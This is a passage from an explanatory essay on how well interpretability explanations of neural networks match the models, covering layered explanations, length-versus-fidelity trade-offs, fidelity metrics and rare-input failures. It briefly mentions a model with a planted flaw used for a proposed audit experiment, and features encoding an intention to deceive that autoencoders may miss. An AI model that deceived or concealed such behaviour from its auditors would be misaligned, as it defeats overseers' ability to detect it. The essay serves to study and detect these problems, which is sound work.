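At the end of this search, the reader has found one feature but hasn't understood the other million. Opening every view would take longer than reading the flat list, since she would also have to read about 350,000 group labels. Layers help people understand the whole only if the upper levels let them predict what is in the views they never open. Olah's hypothetical family of features for 1,000 words in 50 languages would meet this condition. A reader who knew that the family had a feature for each word in each language could correctly guess that there was one for "bread" in Portuguese. If a group were labelled "miscellaneous grammar", she could predict almost nothing about the features in it.

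Layers can also hide connections. Suppose a bank's network refuses people only if they have both high debt and late payments, and the explanation lists debt under "finances" and late payments under "history". Neither group would show that the network combines them. Someone would have to add that fact at a higher level, and a language model writing the group labels might miss it. A loan officer who didn't suspect that postcodes mattered might also never open the group containing them.

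Few studies have tested layered explanations of AI, which hide details until people ask for them. In Anik and Bunt's experiment, layering didn't reliably reduce mental effort, although people felt that they learned more. The detailed descriptions required only moderate effort, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so there may have been little to reduce. An explanation of a million features would be a much harder test of layering.

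Kulesza and colleagues suggest letting people begin with a concrete case and move up to the general account. Their participants looked at the explanations of particular songs far more often than at the flow chart of the whole system. But half of those who did refer to the flow chart described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. A refused applicant could likewise start with her own refusal, then ask how the bank treats people like her.

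### A test on a large model

Researchers could test how much layers help by giving several hundred people explanations of a language model with a known flaw, such as a planted habit of adding chocolate to recipes. One group would get a ranked list of features, and another would get the same features in layers. A third would get layers with the features shuffled between clusters, to separate the effect of good organisation from the effect of seeing only a few features at a time. A fourth would see only examples of the model's outputs. Everyone would have the same amount of time, and the first three groups would have access to the same features.

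Participants would then predict the model's answers to new prompts, say what would happen if someone suppressed a particular feature, and look for the flaw without being told what it was. They would also rate their confidence in each answer. Another group would unknowingly get a layered explanation of a different model. If this group were as confident as the others, confidence would be useless as a measure of understanding.

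The researchers would repeat this with explanations of 100, 10,000 and a million features. If layers overcome the problem of size, people using layers should do almost as well with a million features as with 100, while people using the ranked list get much worse. If both groups get worse at the same rate, layers don't solve the problem. Some questions should depend on features in different branches, where layers are most likely to fail. Some participants should have weeks of practice, because beginners' results would be poor evidence of what an expert with larger chunks could learn.

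## How much fidelity is lost when an explanation is shortened?

A shorter explanation is easier to take in, but it usually matches the model less closely. If we plot the highest fidelity possible at each length, the curve never falls as length increases, because a longer explanation can contain everything in a shorter one. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes the two ends of this curve for networks that mark the parts of an input they relied on. Marking the whole input guarantees perfect fidelity, while marking nothing generally gives poor fidelity.

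Researchers can't try every explanation, so they plot the best ones they have found, and the true curve may be higher. Ameisen and colleagues' pruned graphs give four points on such a plot, and the smaller graphs were less complete.

### Better concepts can improve both

The fidelity lost by shortening an explanation depends on the model. A list of the top 10 features loses far less when contributions fall as 1/rank² than when they fall as 1/rank. Training can change this tradeoff between length and fidelity. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse models whose circuits were much smaller than those of equally capable dense models, and they could make these circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more connections.

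The loss also depends on which concepts the explanation can use. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose debt is more than half their income, and that applicants' debts and incomes vary evenly and independently between zero and $100,000. Without the concept of a debt ratio, an explanation could say that the bank refuses people with debts above $25,000, which matches 87.5% of its decisions. Using a separate debt limit for each of two income bands raises the match to about 94%, and reaching 99% takes 13 bands. A single rule based on the ratio of debt to income matches every decision.

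A better concept can make an explanation both shorter and more faithful. *Evaluating Explanations* applies the same standard to Gross and colleagues' proofs about small transformers, where a good explanation should improve the whole trade-off between a proof's length and the strength of its guarantee. But readers must already know the concept or spend time learning it. In Lage and colleagues' experiment, people took about six seconds longer to answer for each new concept.

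Some models have no better concepts to find. Suppose a network has memorised a million unrelated yes-or-no facts, half of them "yes". Information theory gives the fewest bits that can reproduce them with a given share of errors. This is about 919,000 bits for 1% errors, 531,000 for 10% and 189,000 for 25%, and even the last of these is about 24 kilobytes. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a general version of this limit:

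κ(δ) ≥ R(δ) − c.

Here κ(δ) is the length of the shortest explanation whose average error is at most δ, R(δ) is the fewest bits that can represent the model with that error, and c is a constant that depends on the language of the explanation. For a very short explanation, c could be larger than R(δ), which would make the limit useless. The theorem is therefore more informative about an explanation of a whole model than about a letter to one applicant.

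Shortening an explanation can also make its parts harder to read. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that when features of the data tend to occur together, requiring each feature of a sparse autoencoder to have a single meaning can make the description longer or the approximation worse. If nearly everyone with high debt also has late payments, using one feature for both gives a shorter description than using two. An autoencoder that approximates well with a short description may therefore do so by merging things a person would want to keep apart.

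### Variance and attribution

The amount lost also depends on how one measures it. Suppose an output is the sum of a million independent features that all vary equally, and that each has a weight of 1/rank. A feature's average attribution is proportional to its weight, but its share of the output's variance is proportional to the square of its weight. The top three features have

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 14.39 ≈ 13%

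of the total attribution, but they have

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9) / 1.645 ≈ 83%

of the variance. Covering 83% of the attribution would take more than 80,000 features.

Variance is the better measure for predicting the output on ordinary inputs, because the many small contributions mostly cancel. But an explanation that captures 83% of the variance still has a typical error of √0.17, or about 41%, of the output's standard deviation.

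Attribution gives a better warning about unusual inputs. If each feature is either +1 or −1, the top three can add at most 1.83 to the output, while the other 999,997 could add 12.56 if their contributions all had the same sign. This would almost never happen with independent features, but a language model's features are not independent.

Real networks show a similar gap between variance and importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same string of binary digits. A weighted sum of the digits was enough to answer the easy question, while the hard one needed a more complicated calculation. The network answered both perfectly on new examples, but in the layer just before the answers, the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for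 about 5%.

A common way to simplify activations is to keep only the few directions in which they vary most, called principal components. This is likely to discard the information needed for harder questions first. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network reduced to two components still answered an easy question perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on a hard one. Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features earlier, and training on the hard question first narrowed the gap.

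### Measures in use

The simplest measure is agreement of outputs, which is the share of inputs on which a simplified model gives the same answer as the original. For language models, researchers often compare probabilities instead. If the original gives probability p to each possible next token and the simplified model gives q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum over all tokens of

p × ln(p/q).

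The KL divergence between the original and simplified models' outputs is zero when their probabilities are identical. Suppose the original model gives "Austin" 90% and "Dallas" 10%, and the simplified model gives them 60% and 40%. Both models choose "Austin", but the divergence is 0.23 nats.

Variance explained measures how well an approximation x̂ matches the activations x. It is

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

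where x̄ is the average activation. This score takes no account of whether the model uses the part that is missing.

Loss recovered does take account of that. Researchers put the approximation into the model in place of the real activations and measure the model's loss, meaning its error at predicting text. They then compare this with the loss when they set the activations to zero. *ProtSAE* (2025) gives the usual formula:

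1 − (loss with approximation − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page about one autoencoder with 16,384 features, reports a loss of 2.94 for the original model, 3.05 when the autoencoder's approximation replaces the model's activations, and 12.44 when zeros replace them. The approximation therefore recovers about 99% of the loss (1 − 0.11/9.50), although it explains only 75% of the variance in the activations.

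The score is so high partly because zeroing the activations is a very easy baseline to beat. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and guessing among them at random would give a loss of about 12.45, so the model with zeroed activations is hardly better than random. Researchers still use this baseline, for instance in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

A change to an autoencoder can also improve one of the two measures while barely affecting the other. When He and colleagues raised the target number of active features from 80 to 160 in their lists for Qwen3-1.7B, the variance explained hardly changed, but the model's loss generally got closer to the original.

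In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the amount of computation needed to train a model to the same loss as the one with the autoencoder inserted. When they replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with those from their 16-million-feature autoencoder, the loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation. By the usual measure, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss.

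In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the stricter measure to their decomposition of a small language model's weights. The result depends on which parts they leave switched on.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others partly off at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
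| Only parts with an estimated importance above one half | 3.02 | 8% |

These figures cover nearly the whole model, while the GPT-4 figure covers one layer, so the newer method compares fairly well. But it was applied to a model with only 67 million weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since applied a related method to a model with 8 billion weights.

The computation measure can make a small increase in loss look large. An increase from 2.71 to 2.72 corresponds to losing 18% of the training computation, because models improve slowly near the end of training. Loss recovered can make a large increase look small, so reporting the raw losses too is more informative.

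### Tests by intervention

The measures above compare outputs or activations, but an approximation could match both while working differently inside. Tests by intervention change the model and check whether the explanation predicts the result. For a circuit, researchers usually replace everything outside it and see how well it still does the task. A common score is

f = (m<sub>circuit</sub> − m<sub>empty</sub>) / (m<sub>model</sub> − m<sub>empty</sub>),

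where m is performance on the task and "empty" means that they have replaced every component. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. It can also exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out parts that work against the answer, as with the six parts that predicted "her" more confidently than the full model did.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on what researchers replace in the model and what they replace it with. One published circuit generally scored lower when the replacements were activations from other sentences rather than average activations. Some choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

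Faithfulness scores can rank the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) took circuits found by four automatic methods and checked how well they reproduced the full model's behaviour on new examples. In one set of tasks, the faithfulness score ranked the worse of two circuits higher in 13–24% of pairs, depending on the method. For one method, this rose from 24% to 46%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the researchers used average activations as replacements.

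According to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), the mechanistic interpretability benchmark *MIB* (2025) measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. It then calculates the area under the resulting curve and the area between the curve and 1. This is better than choosing one convenient size, but circuits with under 1% of the connections, the only ones a person could hope to read in a large model, make up only a hundredth of that range of sizes.

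### What the longest lists leave out

Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-4 suggest that lengthening the list of features doesn't steadily reduce the error to zero. Their formula for the error includes a term that doesn't shrink as the list grows. This term alone leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained with 32 active features, and about 18% with 128. The formula must eventually fail, because an infinitely long list could reproduce everything, but it suggests that the error levels off well before then.

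In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of each activation that published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 fail to reconstruct. If x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction, this error is x − x̂. A fixed table of weights could typically predict about half of the error from x, and as much as 72% for some autoencoders. A similar calculation accounted for 70–95% of the variation in the error's size.

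Engels and colleagues call the half that the table predicts "linear" error. It shrank as lists got longer, so some of it probably comes from features not yet in the lists. The remaining "nonlinear" error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers they studied when the number of active features was fixed. When they trained new autoencoders on each kind of error, the one trained on nonlinear error approximated it less well, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. Both kinds increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so one can't dismiss the nonlinear error as harmless noise.

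Choosing the active features more cleverly reduced the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. This supports the idea that longer lists of the same kind of features won't be enough. The evidence for a permanent limit is weaker, because the nonlinear error fell slightly in some other layers as the lists grew.

Longer lists also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as shorter ones. Because the size of the error is predictable, an explanation could come with a warning on inputs that the list is likely to cover badly.

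### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A simplified model can match the original almost perfectly in testing and then fail on new kinds of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of brackets such as "([]){}". The sequences used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and the models had to predict which kind would close next.

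A model that matches closing brackets to opening ones gives each position a list of numbers that determine which earlier positions it attends to. Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists by keeping only the directions along which they varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With four directions kept, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of new sequences whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training.

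The original model was still almost perfect on arrangements that had not appeared in training, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The original was right about 75% of the time on sequences nested more than 10 deep, while a simplified version with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. The simplified models seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed on new sequences.

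Another simplification erred in the other direction. When Friedman and colleagues made the model attend only to the position with the highest score, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting, so someone studying it would have overestimated the original.

A similar gap appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The researchers simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases where the original model was right. For words that had already appeared in the code, simplifying one particular head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on programming languages the model hadn't seen. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words, and there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code. So the problem depends on both the task and the kind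 of new input. These models were still small, but each test simplified only one component, and simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors.

### Rare behaviour

An average weights inputs by how common they are, so it is the wrong test for rare but serious behaviour. Suppose a network does something dangerous on one input in a million. An explanation that leaves this out can agree with the network on 99.9999% of inputs and still be wrong about every dangerous one. Random testing probably wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would take about 3 million inputs to have a 95% chance of including a dangerous one.

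Methods that minimise average error also tend to leave out rare things from the start. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has room for one more feature. Adding a feature with a strength of 1 that is active on one token in 10 million would lower the average squared error by 0.0000001. Splitting a common feature, active on one token in 1,000, might lower the squared error by only 0.01 on each of those tokens, but that would lower the average by 0.00001, 100 times as much. Training would therefore split the common feature, even if the rare one represented an intention to deceive.

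Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* that published circuits can match the full model much less closely on some inputs than they do on average. One of these circuits is for sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". The researchers replaced the model's activations outside the circuit with those from another sentence and measured the divergence between the circuit and the full model on a million pairs of sentences. The average divergence was 5.15, at which the circuit typically makes the model's likely words about 170 times less probable. The maximum was 14.64, at which it makes them over two million times less probable.

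The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A circuit for completing phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" was more reliable, with a maximum of 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. This test was harsher than the ones researchers had used to find the circuits because it paired sentences more freely, but a person relying on a circuit would want to know about such failures.

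Reporting fidelity separately for different groups can show whether an explanation is less faithful for some of them. Subhash and colleagues use the term "homogeneity" to mean that an explanation is equally good for different inputs or groups of people. An explanation could match 98% of a bank's decisions overall while matching 99% for most applicants and only 79% for a minority of one in 20. Separate figures would reveal this gap only if someone had measured fidelity for that minority.

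### Faithful for the question asked

A defender of short explanations can reply that an explanation needs to be faithful only about what the reader wants to know. For example, an applicant who asks why the bank refused her doesn't need an explanation that also covers business loans. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* defines faithfulness in this relative way, by measuring the error that matters to the person interpreting the model. The reply is convincing when the writer states which cases the explanation covers, reports its error on those cases, and tests it on others.

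The cases used to test an explanation should include those to which readers will apply it. Suppose an explanation names five features, and researchers test it on altered copies of the input in which each feature has an even chance of being removed. Only one copy in 32 contains all five. If every copy counts equally, the explanation could be wrong whenever all five are present and still be right about 97% of the time. Yet readers would apply it to those cases. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) warns of this problem and finds that allowing more features doesn't necessarily fix it. When the explanation was anchored to the case in question, a low average error usually meant that it also held in the cases it picked out.

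The error should be reported with its measure and baseline, because the same autoencoder can be "99% faithful" or "75% faithful" depending on which are used. The report should also include the worst case anyone has found and how they searched for it.

Testing an explanation on inputs outside the original range shows how far it can be trusted. Friedman and colleagues' four-dimensional model would fail such a test on unfamiliar arrangements of brackets. Gao and colleagues' explanation of how a sparse model counts brackets did better. It implied that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets instead of one, and the model made that mistake when the researchers tried it.

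The reply is much weaker for questions about whether a model will ever do something, because such questions cover every possible input and the answer may lie in what the explanation leaves out. An auditor can search for inputs or changes that make the explanation fail, but the result depends on how thoroughly she searches. If Bushnaq and colleagues had stopped their search for damaging changes after 20 steps, they would have missed the complete failure that appeared by step 160.
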